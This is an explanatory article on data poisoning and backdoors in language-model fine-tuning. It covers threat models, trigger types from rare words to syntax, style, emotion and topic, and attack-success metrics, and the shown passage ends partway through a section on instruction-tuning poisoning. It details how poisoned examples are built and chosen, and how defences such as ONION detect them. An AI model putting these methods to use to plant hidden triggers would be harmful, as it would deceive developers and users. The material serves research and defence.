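# Data poisoning of language model fine-tuning, from rare-word triggers to topics and languages

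## What poisoning a fine-tuning set means and how its effect is measured

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples to change what the finished model does. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants can be poisoned during fine-tuning, the comparatively short training that turns a general text predictor into a usable product. The attacker usually ties the misbehaviour to some condition in the input, called the trigger, so a poisoned model can pass every ordinary test. The learned link between trigger and misbehaviour is called a backdoor.

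### Where fine-tuning data comes from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, much of it scraped from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective dataset. For older systems, this dataset typically held labeled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and training on it produced a classifier. Chat systems instead go through instruction tuning, in which each example pairs an instruction with a desired response, and the model learns to respond in the same way to instructions it has not seen.

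Few developers write all of their fine-tuning data themselves. *InstructGPT*, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, began with prompts from contractors, because nobody yet had a model that accepted instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that, for most of the project, the team took prompts directly from outside users of its service. A year later, developers no longer needed human writers. Yan, Yadav and colleagues ran the experiments in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) on Alpaca, whose 52,000 fine-tuning examples all came from an OpenAI model.

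Recent sets mix all of these origins. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, lists 2,268,468 examples for the supervised fine-tuning of the family's smaller reasoning model. The prompts include 83,054 from WildChat (a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots), 98,597 from the multilingual dataset Aya, and about 750,000 from a public mathematics collection. Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses. The team then filtered out examples with unclear licences, broken reasoning, failed code tests or heavy repetition. None of the listed filters is designed to detect deliberate tampering. But a stranger whose conversation ends up in WildChat supplies only the prompt, and DeepSeek R1 writes a new response, which makes it much harder to plant a particular answer.

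Attackers can also poison a fine-tuning set through user feedback. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that both instruction tuning and training on human ratings may deliberately draw on large numbers of people. It also says that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world. Most of the cases it documents involve systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down in 2016 after less than a day on Twitter.

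### The usual threat model

A threat model states what the attacker can and cannot do. Yan and colleagues use a typical one, in which the attacker can insert a small amount of data into the instruction-tuning set but cannot control the training algorithm or the finished model when it runs. The developer and the users are honest. The attacker introduces the poisoned examples by publishing a dataset that the developer adopts or by working as an annotator.

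This is also the most common assumption in the research that *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys. The survey lists three alternatives: the attacker can directly access the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), distribute a tampered adapter (a small add-on set of weights that others download), or use a commercial fine-tuning service, where the attacker can only upload data and watch the output.

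Some papers give the attacker more than control over data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), the attacker also chooses the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, then hands over a finished model. Fendley, Staley and colleagues point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) that many papers that limit the attacker to changing data still assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test attacks against it beforehand. Success under those conditions is weaker evidence that an attack would work for an outsider who sees neither the rest of the data nor the training settings.

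Two other attacks can produce similar misbehaviour. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights or the training procedure directly. In prompt injection, the attacker doesn't touch training but puts instructions into text that the model reads while it is running, such as a web page that a chatbot retrieves. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The model returns to normal when the injected text is removed, whereas a backdoor stays in the weights and can work without tampering at the moment of use. If the trigger is an odd word, however, somebody still has to get that word into the input.

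### A formal definition, and the kinds of trigger

The standard definition comes from text classification, and Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, set it out in full. Take a clean training set of *n* pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a text and *y* its correct label. The attacker selects *m* of the pairs, applies a trigger function *t* to each text (say, one that inserts a word) and replaces each label with a target label *b*. The developer trains a model *g* on the *m* altered pairs together with the *n* − *m* untouched ones. For a new text *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker wants:

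- *g*(*x*) = *y*, the normal output when the trigger is absent;
- *g*(*t*(*x*)) = *b*, the target output when it is present.

Both lines state goals, and a real backdoored model meets each goal for some share of inputs. Most of the field's metrics estimate those shares.

The definition has to be looser for generative models. An instruction has many acceptable responses, so "normal" means the sort of response that a model trained on clean data would give, and *b* is a property that many different texts can have. Yan and colleagues also define the trigger more broadly, as a set *T* of instructions that share some characteristic, so it need not be an alteration of the input. The attacker can describe this set in words but could never list all its members. The model shows the target behaviour if *x* belongs to *T* and responds normally otherwise. In their attack, virtual prompt injection, the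 target behaviour is to act on an instruction that the user never gave. The definition also covers the word inserted to trigger a classifier, with *T* as the set of all texts that contain the word.

Suppose that the target behaviour is harmless, and the model recommends tea. The types of trigger in the research literature would then look like this:

| Type of trigger | Condition in the input | Harmless example: the model recommends tea when... |
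|---|---|---|
| Token trigger | A fixed word, phrase or sentence | the request contains the word "marzipan" |
| Structure trigger | A grammatical pattern, whatever the words | the request opens with a subordinate clause |
| Style trigger | A manner of writing, whatever the words | the request reads like a nursery rhyme |
| Scenario trigger | A class of requests defined by meaning | the user asks anything about breakfast |
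| Mixed-language trigger | A fixed order of languages within one input | a sentence in French comes before one in German |
| Language-identity trigger | The use of one particular language | the whole request is in Dutch |

Fendley and colleagues call a trigger "concrete" when a simple string operation produces it, as in the first row, and a "meta-trigger" when the input has to satisfy a more abstract test, as with syntax or style. Hardly anyone types "marzipan" into a request by accident, so a token trigger is mostly activated by people who know it or who copy text from someone who does. But people ask about breakfast every day, and Dutch speakers write in Dutch. Users therefore activate scenario and language-identity triggers without knowing that a trigger exists, and the attacker doesn't need access to the system when they do.

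### Backdoors, targeted poisoning and indiscriminate poisoning

Older work on poisoning, most of it on image classifiers, distinguishes attacks by which inputs the model gets wrong. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual three definitions. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the model's error rate on inputs in general. Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on a specific set of test inputs, which the attacker does not alter. Backdoor poisoning aims to cause errors on any input that contains the attacker's pattern. Indiscriminate poisoning is the easiest to notice because, as NIST observes, it lowers the standard performance metrics that developers already monitor.

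A topic trigger does not fit neatly under either of the other two definitions. The user's question about breakfast reaches the model unchanged, as in targeted poisoning. But the attacker has not chosen particular questions in advance, so the model has to recognise new ones by a condition it has learned, as in a backdoor attack. Yan and colleagues say in a footnote that their attack is, strictly speaking, targeted poisoning and that they use "backdoor" loosely. Fendley and colleagues address the same difficulty by allowing an "identity trigger", a trigger function that returns the input unchanged. NIST has another category, subpopulation poisoning, for attacks that generalise to a whole group of inputs, and places it under targeted poisoning. Its chapter on generative models also gives, as an example of targeted poisoning, a model that produces degenerate output whenever a query contains a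 certain trigger word, although this is a backdoor by most other definitions.

Because usage is so unsettled, the distinction Li and colleagues draw is more useful. They call an attack a backdoor if conditions in the input control the abnormal behaviour and the model otherwise stays roughly normal. If the behaviour shifts over a broad range of inputs and needs no trigger, they call it safety alignment drift. By this definition, an attack triggered by a topic or a language is a backdoor.

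### Correct and incorrect labels

In the classifier attack above, the poisoned examples have wrong labels. For example, a hostile review containing the trigger word might be labeled "positive". This is dirty-label poisoning, and a person who read the training set carefully could catch it. In clean-label poisoning, every example has the label that a human reader would give it. NIST describes this as a limit on the attacker, who can shape the examples but not their labels, as when antivirus engines label files that anyone may upload. Fendley and colleagues consider only whether a human would agree with the label, so their definition also covers an attacker who controls the labels but leaves them correct.

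Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, but rely on weaker assumptions about the attacker. They are also studied less, with 15 of the 65 papers in the review by Fendley and colleagues addressing the clean-label property.

Instruction data has responses instead of labels, so a poisoned example counts as clean if its response is a plausible answer to the instruction. For example, a pot of tea is a reasonable answer to a question about what goes well with toast. Nothing is wrong with that example alone, and the slant appears only across a hundred like it. Because plausibility is a matter of degree, the boundary between clean and dirty examples is less sharp than it is when classifying a film review as positive or not.

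### Measuring the effect

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 50,000 examples, 100 of which an attacker supplied. Each of the attacker's examples answers a question about breakfast by recommending tea. The poison count is 100, and the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, is 100 / 50,000 = 0.2%. A tester then asks the fine-tuned model 200 new breakfast questions, and 150 of the answers recommend tea. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that produce the target behaviour, is 150 / 200 = 75%.

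Some models recommend tea even without being poisoned. If a model trained on clean data does so on 20 of the same 200 questions, its rate is 10%, and the attack added 65 percentage points. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way for the 75% rate and about 7 for the difference, so a gap of a few points between two attacks tested this way could be due to chance.

Many papers report attack success rate (ASR) without comparing it to the rate in a clean model, and Shen and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. They tested triggered inputs from several published attacks on models trained without poisoned data. On BERT, a widely used text encoder, a fixed inserted trigger had an ASR of 8.92% in the clean model and 100% in the poisoned one on a sentiment dataset. For sentences rewritten into a particular syntactic pattern, the figures were 25.46% and 98.18%.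 For sentences rewritten in the style of the Bible, they were 79.98% and 94.70%. On a hate-speech dataset rewritten as poetry, they were 88.55% and 90.04%, so the backdoor added only about 1.5 percentage points.

They found two explanations. Rewriting can produce text so unlike the training data that any model makes errors on it, and it can change the meaning so that the attacker's target label becomes correct. They propose reporting the difference between the two models' rates. The published formula uses the absolute difference, which would give a positive score to an attack that made the target behaviour rarer, so a signed difference is safer.

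The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which test inputs are counted. *BITE* (2022), a paper on a word-based attack, measures ASR only on inputs whose true label differs from the target label. If all inputs were counted, an unpoisoned classifier that made no errors would have an ASR of 50% on a test set with two equally common labels, because half the inputs already have the target label.

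For generated text, a person or program must decide whether each response shows the target behaviour. Fendley and colleagues handle this with a success function that scores each output between 0 and 1, and the tester averages the scores over the test set. Yan and colleagues searched for an exact line of code in one experiment and had ChatGPT judge the sentiment of responses in another. A string search is rarely ambiguous, but a language model judge makes mistakes that affect the ASR. Comparison with an unpoisoned model helps here too. The same judge found negative sentiment in none of the unpoisoned model's responses about Joe Biden, but in 6% of those about OpenAI and 10% of those about abortion.

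The definition also requires clean performance, meaning that the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. For a classifier, this is accuracy on an unaltered test set. For Alpaca, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses to 218 general instructions on a scale of 1 to 10. The poisoned models scored between 5.0 and 5.2, and the clean one scored 5.1. A broad average like this can miss a trigger that is wider than the attacker intended, so they also tested contrast instructions, which make the same kinds of request about other topics. In the invented case, these might be questions about lunch. If the tea appears in those answers too, the model has learned a broader condition than "breakfast", and the developer is more likely to notice.

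In an early experiment, *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) used a sentence as the trigger against an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text. At a poisoning rate of 1% (100 examples), the highest ASR was around 95%, while accuracy on clean texts stayed close to the clean model's 84.5%. At poisoning rates above 2%, every version of the attack had an ASR above 96%, so adding more poisoned examples could raise it only slightly.

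The number of examples an attacker had to supply depends on the size of the training set as well as the poisoning rate. A 1% rate meant 100 examples in that experiment and 520 in the main experiments on Alpaca. Those 520 would make up about 0.02% of the *Olmo 3* set. In the invented case, if the developer doubles the clean data from 49,900 examples to 99,800, the poisoning rate falls from 0.2% to about 0.1%, but the attacker's 100 examples remain. Researchers disagree about whether the rate or the count determines an attack's success. An experiment that keeps the size of the training set fixed cannot separate their effects, because the rate and the count rise and fall together.

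## Rare words, sentence structure and style as triggers, 2017 to 2022

### From road signs to film reviews

Research on backdoors in neural networks started with images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train an image classifier, or who downloads a finished one. The customer tests the model on labeled pictures kept back for this purpose and rejects it if its accuracy is too low, so a dishonest trainer has to deliver a model that does well on any picture the customer is likely to try. In one experiment, a classifier of US road signs took a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. The backdoor also survived when the network was retrained to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network performed 25% worse on average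 when the trigger was in the picture.

The customer chooses the network's design, so the attacker cannot simply add a second network that looks for the sticker and overrules the one that reads the sign. A single set of weights has to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues achieved this mainly by poisoning the training set. But their attacker could also change the learning rate or set the weights by hand, and so had far more power than someone who only contributes data.

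Triggers are harder to hide in text than in images, because an extra word usually breaks the grammar of a sentence or its train of thought, whereas a stop sign with a Post-it note on it is still plainly a stop sign. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* used a whole sentence as the trigger, such as "I watched this 3D movie", and inserted it at a random point in IMDB film reviews. The attacker had a small amount of the training data but knew nothing about the model's structure or training algorithm, which is much closer to the usual threat model for fine-tuning. The trigger sentence is good English, but it looks out of place in the middle of a complaint about the acting.

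### Rare words and common words

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, reduced the trigger to a short, meaningless string such as "cf" or "bb". The victim downloads a pretrained model whose weights the attacker has altered (model poisoning) and fine-tunes it on clean data. The attack, RIPPLES, modifies the attacker's training objective to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. It also adjusts the trigger words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) so that the model associates them more strongly with the target label. The ASR was as high as 100%, although the attacker saw neither the victim's data nor the training settings.

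Plain poisoning, in which the attacker only inserts rare words and changes labels, worked almost as well as RIPPLES when Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *ONION*. They fine-tuned each poisoned BERT model on clean data before testing it. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, the ASR was 100% for RIPPLES and 99.89% for plain poisoning. On a set of news articles sorted by topic, the figures were 98.90% and 94.18%. Clean data hardly ever contains "cf", which is probably why fine-tuning on it does so little to undo what the model has learned about the word.

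In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) tried a wider range of triggers, including words of different frequencies, altered characters within a word and changes of verb tense. They also used an automatic BERT-based comparison and a user study to check whether the altered text kept its meaning. Participants found that the versions designed to preserve meaning did so significantly better than the others.

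A common word makes a poor trigger because it also appears in clean data. Suppose the attacker wants the word "film" to produce the label "positive". Many unpoisoned reviews in the training set contain "film" and are negative, and each of them weakens the link. If the model learns the link anyway, ordinary reviewers will often trigger it by accident.

Qi and colleagues' results for an LSTM on SST-2 show both effects. With a rare word as the trigger, the ASR was 94.05% and clean accuracy was 76.88%, compared with 78.97% for an unpoisoned model. With a common word, the ASR was only 58.28%, and clean accuracy fell to 70.89%. BERT learned the common word much better, with an ASR of 93.30%, but fine-tuning on clean data cut this to 65.64%.

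A rare word avoids these accidents but is easy to find. Film reviews rarely contain "cf", so a person who reads a few dozen poisoned examples is likely to spot the pattern, and a program that counts words can do the same. Kurita and colleagues proposed such a defence, which checks how often possible trigger words occur and how they relate to the output label.

### Poisoned examples that leave out the trigger

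Searching the training data for a trigger phrase won't find poisoned examples that don't contain it. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 poisoned examples to a sentiment model's training set. The model then frequently labeled texts containing "James Bond" as positive, although none of the 50 examples mentioned him.

The method relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity affects another. Every training example shifts the model's weights slightly, and two texts with no words in common can shift them in similar directions. Wallace and colleagues used gradients to construct examples that would change how the model treated the chosen phrase. A developer who noticed that the model treated James Bond oddly and searched the data for his name would find only unpoisoned reviews.

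They also applied the attack to two other tasks. A language model produced negative text after the phrase "Apple iPhone", and a translation system translated "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". All three triggers are fixed phrases that people use in ordinary writing, so the backdoor can affect users who have never heard of the attacker. "James Bond" is also far rarer in general than "film", which limits the damage to performance on clean inputs.

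A practical weakness of the attack is that the attacker needs a model to compute gradients on, and an outsider has to hope that the victim's model responds to training in the same way. Wallace and colleagues also propose three defences that mitigate the attack, but each reduces accuracy or requires extra work from human annotators.

### How ONION removes inserted words

ONION, a defence by Qi and colleagues, relies on the way an inserted word disrupts a sentence. It cleans each text just before the classifier processes it, without changing the training data or the weights, so it also works for someone who has downloaded a finished model and never saw the training data.

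The defence measures fluency by perplexity. A language model reads a text of *n* words and assigns each word *w*ᵢ a probability, given the words before it. The perplexity of the text is

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) ).

If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model had to choose among 20 equally likely words at each step. Surprising words push it up. (Real language models divide text into word fragments, but the principle is the same.)

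ONION then proceeds in four steps:

1. Compute the perplexity *p*₀ of the complete text with GPT-2, an openly available language model from OpenAI.
2. Remove one word, compute the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what remains, and put the word back. Repeat this for every word.
3. Give each word a suspicion score, *f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ. A high score means that the text reads much better without the word.
4. Delete all words whose score is above a threshold and pass the remaining text to the classifier.

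The paper gives the example "I really love cf this 3D movie". Suppose for simplicity that the six ordinary words each have a probability of 1/20 and "cf" has a probability of one in a million. The perplexity of the whole sentence is then about 94. Removing "cf" lowers it to 20, so "cf" has a suspicion score of about 74. Removing only "really" raises it from 94 to about 121, because the rare word has more weight in a shorter sentence, so "really" has a score of about −28. Any threshold between 0 and 70 would delete only "cf".

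In real sentences, harmless words can also score highly. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger "tq" scored 211.49, but the surname "Jagger" in the same sentence scored 85.85. In a clean review, "soccer" scored 86.90, slightly more than the trigger "mb" scored elsewhere. ONION deleted an average of 0.63 words from each normal SST-2 sentence, though this rarely changed the label that BERT gave it. Averaged over all the attacks and datasets, ONION lowered the ASR by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about 1 point. An earlier defence, BKI, removes suspicious examples from the training data instead. On SST-2, when the model's user controlled training, BKI lowered the ASR by an average of 16 points and ONION by 44.

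ONION reduces the attack success rate only when it finds the trigger. In a test on BERT with one rare trigger word per sentence, it found about three quarters of the triggers. The attack success rate was 18% when ONION found the trigger and remained 100% when it missed, however many other words it had deleted. Overall, the attack would still have worked about 40% of the time against a user who relied on ONION alone.

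Rarity is only part of what makes a trigger detectable. On the same dataset, ONION reduced the ASR by 60 points for rare words and by 67 for words of medium frequency, since a familiar word in the wrong place also makes a sentence less fluent. It reduced the ASR by only 24 points for a fixed trigger sentence, probably because the words of a fluent sentence make one another more predictable, so removing any one of them changes the perplexity little.

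### Replacing words with synonyms

An attacker can avoid adding a conspicuous word by replacing existing words with synonyms. A single fixed synonym would still be a token trigger, so the attacker trains a second model, called a trigger inserter, alongside the victim model. For each word that has synonyms, the inserter can keep the original or replace it. It learns which combinations of words reliably make the victim predict the target label, and these combinations vary from sentence to sentence.

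With 10% of the SST-2 training set poisoned in this way, the ASR on BERT was 97.2%, and ONION lowered it only to 92.9%. For an attack that inserted a rare word, ONION lowered the ASR from 100% to 17.8%. The learning is essential, because a simpler attack that always chose the rarest synonym had an ASR of 55.2%. Human inspectors also found the substitutions much harder to spot than inserted words.

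Some of the replacements were poor, however. "Years" became "weeks" in a report about a legal dispute, and "stock options" became "load keys". The attack also assumes that the attacker can train the inserter and the victim together, which is impossible for someone who contributes examples to a dataset and never sees the model.

### Sentence structure as a trigger

Fanchao Qi, who led *ONION*, also led two papers on triggers that ONION is badly suited to detect. The first, *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), used a grammatical pattern as its trigger. It describes each sentence by a syntactic template, the top two layers of the sentence's grammatical tree. "I like apples." has the template "noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop". The trigger was the template "subordinate clause, comma, noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop".

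To create the poisoned examples, they used SCPN, a paraphrasing network that tries to rewrite a sentence to fit a given template. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". They discarded paraphrases with repeated words or very high perplexity, gave the rest the target label and mixed them into the training set. An attacker can do all of this without controlling the training process.

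On SST-2, the ASR was 98.18% for BERT and 93.08% for an LSTM. BERT's ASR was above 99% on a dataset of offensive tweets and on one of news articles. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, by 1.3 points for BERT on SST-2. ONION lowered BERT's ASR on SST-2 only to 98.02%, because every word in the rewritten sentence belongs there and there is no outlier to delete.

The team chose this template because it was the least frequent of the 20 that SCPN handled best, making up 0.01% of the SST-2 training set. Results with other templates resemble those for words. With the most common template, which accounts for 32% of the sentences, the ASR on BERT fell to 88.90% and clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the rarest one. However, a pattern that is rare in one dataset may be common in another. Film reviews in SST-2 are mostly short remarks, while a set of legal or medical questions could contain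 many sentences that begin with "if" or "when".

The attack also used a lot of poisoned data. For BERT, the poisoning rate was 20%, or about 1,384 of the 6,920 SST-2 training examples, and it was 30% when the victim later fine-tuned the model on clean data. Qi and colleagues chose these rates to maximise the ASR while keeping the loss of clean accuracy below 2%, so lower rates might also have worked. At the 20% rate, a developer who counted sentence patterns would have seen the trigger's pattern go from about one sentence to a fifth of the dataset.

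Human inspectors read 40 poisoned and 160 normal sentences one at a time and decided whether a person had written each one or a machine had altered it. Qi and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that were poisoned with the share of poisoned sentences that the inspectors flagged. The inspectors scored 72.50 out of 100 for inserted words but 9.90 for the grammatical trigger, which is worse than the score of about 20 they would have got by flagging one sentence in five at random.

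Two further defences altered whole sentences. Translating each test sentence into Chinese and back lowered the ASR on BERT from 98.18% to 91.64%. Rewriting every sentence with the most common template, a defence designed for this attack, lowered it to 61.97%. Both reduced clean accuracy by more than 10 points, and *Hidden Killer* calls them impractical.

The paper also suggests that more capable models might be easier to attack in this way because they are better at learning abstract features. As evidence, a small classifier could distinguish rewritten from original sentences with 96.58% accuracy using BERT's internal representations, but only 78.4% using the LSTM's. The BERT model with additional clean fine-tuning does not fit this pattern. Compared with the LSTM, it did far better on this test (93.23%) but had a slightly lower ASR (91.53%). With only three models and one dataset, this is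 little more than a hypothesis.

### Writing style as a trigger

In *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021), Qi, Chen and colleagues used a writing style as the trigger instead of a grammatical pattern. They rewrote text with STRAP, whose developers paraphrased passages in a given style into neutral English and then trained a model to turn the neutral versions back into the originals. A model trained this way on the Bible turned a film review's praise for a "stunning lyrical work" into praise for "a mighty work of the lord".

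The team tested how well the victim model could learn to distinguish original sentences from versions rewritten in each of five styles: the Bible, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. BERT recognised the Bible style most accurately (94.69%) and tweets least accurately (78.43%). Attack success rates on SST-2 were also highest for the Bible (94.70%) and lowest for tweets (72.30%), with the other three styles between 91% and 92%.

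Unlike the grammatical attack, the style attack also changes the training procedure. The victim model is also trained to predict whether each example is poisoned, which helps it learn the style. An attacker who could only supply data could not add this objective, and without it the ASR for the Bible style was 92.16%, about 2.5 points lower.

Across three datasets and three models, the attack success rate ranged from 90% to 98%, slightly lower than with inserted words or sentences. But the ONION defense lowered it by less than 1 percentage point on average, compared with 67 points for inserted words and 45 for an inserted sentence.

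The table compares the main results for BERT on SST-2. The upper three rows come from *Hidden Killer* and the lower three from *Mind the Style of Text!*

| Trigger | ASR without defence | ASR with ONION | Human inspectors' F1 for poisoned sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.30% | 72.50 |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81.31% | 86.77 |
| Sentence structure | 98.18% | 98.02% | 9.90 |
| Rare word (RIPPLES) | 100% | 24.56% | 85.37 |
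| Fixed sentence | 100% | 30.92% | 83.33 |
| Bible style | 94.70% | 94.59% | 15.09 |

In the two rows for a fixed sentence, ONION left the ASR at 81% in one experiment and 31% in the other, although both used the same model and dataset and the trigger sentences differed only in the tense of one verb. ONION's threshold may explain part of the gap, since it has to be tuned for each experiment. Small differences between defended attacks in separate papers therefore mean very little. The results for structure and style do not depend on such details, because ONION barely affected them.

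*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) also used style transfer models to build triggers, on the grounds that added words distort a sentence's meaning and look abnormal. A later paper on clean-label attacks, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), describes a trade-off between success and concealment. A distinctive style such as the Bible's may work better as a trigger but is easier to spot as an outlier. Even grammatical text with low perplexity can look out of place in a particular dataset, as a thousand film reviews in biblical style would.

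Triggers based on syntax or style may also be less effective than those based on words. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) argues this, and the table shows the same pattern for attacks without a defense, though for sentence structure the difference is less than 2 points.

### Changed meanings and texts that resist rewriting

All of these attacks rely on the assumption that the rewritten text keeps the original meaning. Shen and colleagues doubted this, because rewriting can change the meaning so that the target label becomes correct.

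*Mind the Style of Text!* contains evidence that changing a review's style can also change its sentiment. In a separate experiment without any poisoning, the team rewrote reviews in various styles until an ordinary classifier made a mistake. Three annotators then compared 200 of the successful rewrites with the originals and found that only 49.5% had kept their sentiment. For SCPN, the tool behind the grammatical trigger, the figure was 43%. These percentages probably exaggerate the problem for backdoors, because selecting rewrites that change the classifier's answer tends to favor those that have changed the meaning. But they show that neither tool reliably preserves sentiment. Some published examples of poisoned sentences have similar flaws. In *Hidden Killer*, "interesting and fun" became "interesting and funny", and a sarcastic remark about a crime film came out garbled.

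Accounting for the objection lowers the reported attack success rate (ASR) for sentence-structure triggers, but the attack is still strong. When Shen and colleagues compared poisoned models with unpoisoned ones, the backdoor accounted for about 73 percentage points of the ASR on SST-2.

The 15-point gain for the Bible style is harder to interpret. It was about three quarters of the largest possible gain, which was only 20 points, so the style may be an effective trigger that the experiment could not properly measure. For hate speech rewritten as poetry, the gain was only about an eighth of the possible maximum, which is weak evidence for any backdoor. A fair test would need rewrites whose meaning people had checked before running the model on them.

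Some texts may also be unable to take the trigger at all. A two-word review such as "utterly boring" has nothing to put in a subordinate clause, so the paraphraser, SCPN, has to invent something. SCPN works only with the 20 most frequent templates in its training data, which had too few examples of the rest. Synonym replacement has the same problem when few words in a sentence have usable synonyms. In those cases the attack success rate was lower, though still above 75%.

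This limitation matters more when the attacker uses the backdoor than when they create it. During poisoning, they can choose training examples that rewrite well, and *Hidden Killer* does this by filtering out bad paraphrases. Later, they may need a particular message to pass a spam filter or hate-speech detector with its content intact. An attacker who writes the message can compose it in the required form, but one who wants the model to mishandle someone else's text has to alter that text first or rely on it containing the trigger by chance.

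Without poisoning, style rewrites fooled BERT on 91% of film reviews but only 51% of texts in the hate-speech dataset. Abusive words have few substitutes, and Qi and colleagues suspected that they survive paraphrasing. With the backdoor, the ASR on the hate-speech dataset was about 91%, because the model only has to detect the style, even if the abusive words remain. The unpoisoned model's own errors may again account for part of that figure.

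### Style and emotion in large language models, 2026

Most of the models attacked in these experiments were small classifiers. BERT, the largest of the three in the style experiments, has 110 million parameters and outputs one of a handful of labels. The old triggers are now used mainly as standard test cases. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests a defence against rare words, a fixed phrase and the template from *Hidden Killer*, with 10% of the examples outside the target class poisoned.

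Newer attacks apply style triggers to models that write whole responses. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) divides triggers into character, word, sentence and style triggers. It considers style triggers the hardest to detect because a good rewrite keeps the text fluent and preserves its meaning. It also finds that most backdoor research on large language models still relies on fixed words or sentences.

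Generative models pose another difficulty for the attacker because standard fine-tuning trains them on every part of the response at once. The passage the attacker cares about receives only part of the training signal, so the resulting behaviour can be unstable. The paper's attack, BadStyle, addresses this by changing how the attacker inserts the backdoor. In its threat model, the attacker is the company that supplies the model and so controls its training. The results are therefore relevant to whether to trust a supplier, but are weak evidence of what a stranger could achieve by adding examples to someone else's dataset.

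The same paper criticises earlier work for rarely explaining how triggered text would reach a deployed model in ordinary use. Almost nobody, for example, would write a film review in biblical style unless they knew about the backdoor.

Emotion is a more natural candidate for a trigger. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that emotional style produces a consistent shift in a large language model's internal representations, distinguishable from the meaning of the text. Its attack, Paraesthesia, poisons fine-tuning data to link this shift to a behaviour the attacker chooses. The triggered inputs need not share any word or grammatical template, so defenders have no fixed string to search for or delete.

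If the trigger were an emotion such as anger, a customer with a genuine complaint could activate the backdoor without any prompting from an attacker. Such activations are a drawback for an attacker who wants to control exactly when the model misbehaves, but they are the goal for one who wants to reach as many angry customers as possible. Anger also has the same problem as common words, because clean training data is likely to contain angry messages with normal responses, which would weaken the backdoor.

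## Poisoned instructions and responses, 2023

A backdoor in a sentiment classifier affects only judgements of sentiment. An attacker who also wanted to corrupt a spam filter had to poison a second dataset, because the filter was a separate model. Instruction tuning trained one model to do many tasks, from classifying reviews to translating letters.

Developers train models on many tasks because what a model learns from some tasks carries over to others, including ones not in the training set. An attacker can exploit this by poisoning examples from a few tasks. If those examples teach the model to associate a name with praise, the association can also appear in tasks without poisoned examples.

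### Choosing poisoned examples

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, ran what they describe as the first test of this cross-task poisoning on large language models. Their attacker can add 50 to 500 examples to a much larger training set but cannot see the victim model's weights. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase, usually "James Bond". In the first experiments, the attacker wanted the model to give any text containing the phrase the favourable label, such as "positive" for a film review or "not toxic" for an online comment.

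A clean-label attack could add texts that praise James Bond and are correctly labeled positive. Hostile texts about him that are mislabeled as positive link his name to the positive label more strongly, because the name is the only part of the text that helps explain the label.

To find the most effective examples, the team took existing datasets, had a program replace names in them with the trigger phrase, and scored the resulting texts. The score comes from a thought experiment about a much simpler model, a linear classifier. It gives each phrase a weight, adds up the weights of the phrases in a text, and converts the sum *z* into a probability that the text is positive. Suppose that a text contains the trigger *x* times and has the label "positive". The gradient of the training loss *L* with respect to the trigger's weight *w* is then

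∂*L*/∂*w* = −*x* / (1 + e^*z*).

Training moves the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a large negative gradient makes the trigger's weight much more positive. With one mention in a clearly positive text (*z* = 2), the gradient is about −0.12. With three mentions in a clearly negative text (*z* = −2), it is about −2.64, or 22 times as large. The best poisoned examples for a linear classifier are therefore texts that mention the trigger often and that the model classifies as negative. Wan and colleagues combined these two criteria in a score, using the predictions of an instruction-tuned language model instead of a linear classifier.

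In the clean-label case, this search finds texts that are barely positive. It also finds many texts mislabeled in the original dataset, which the team removed by hand.

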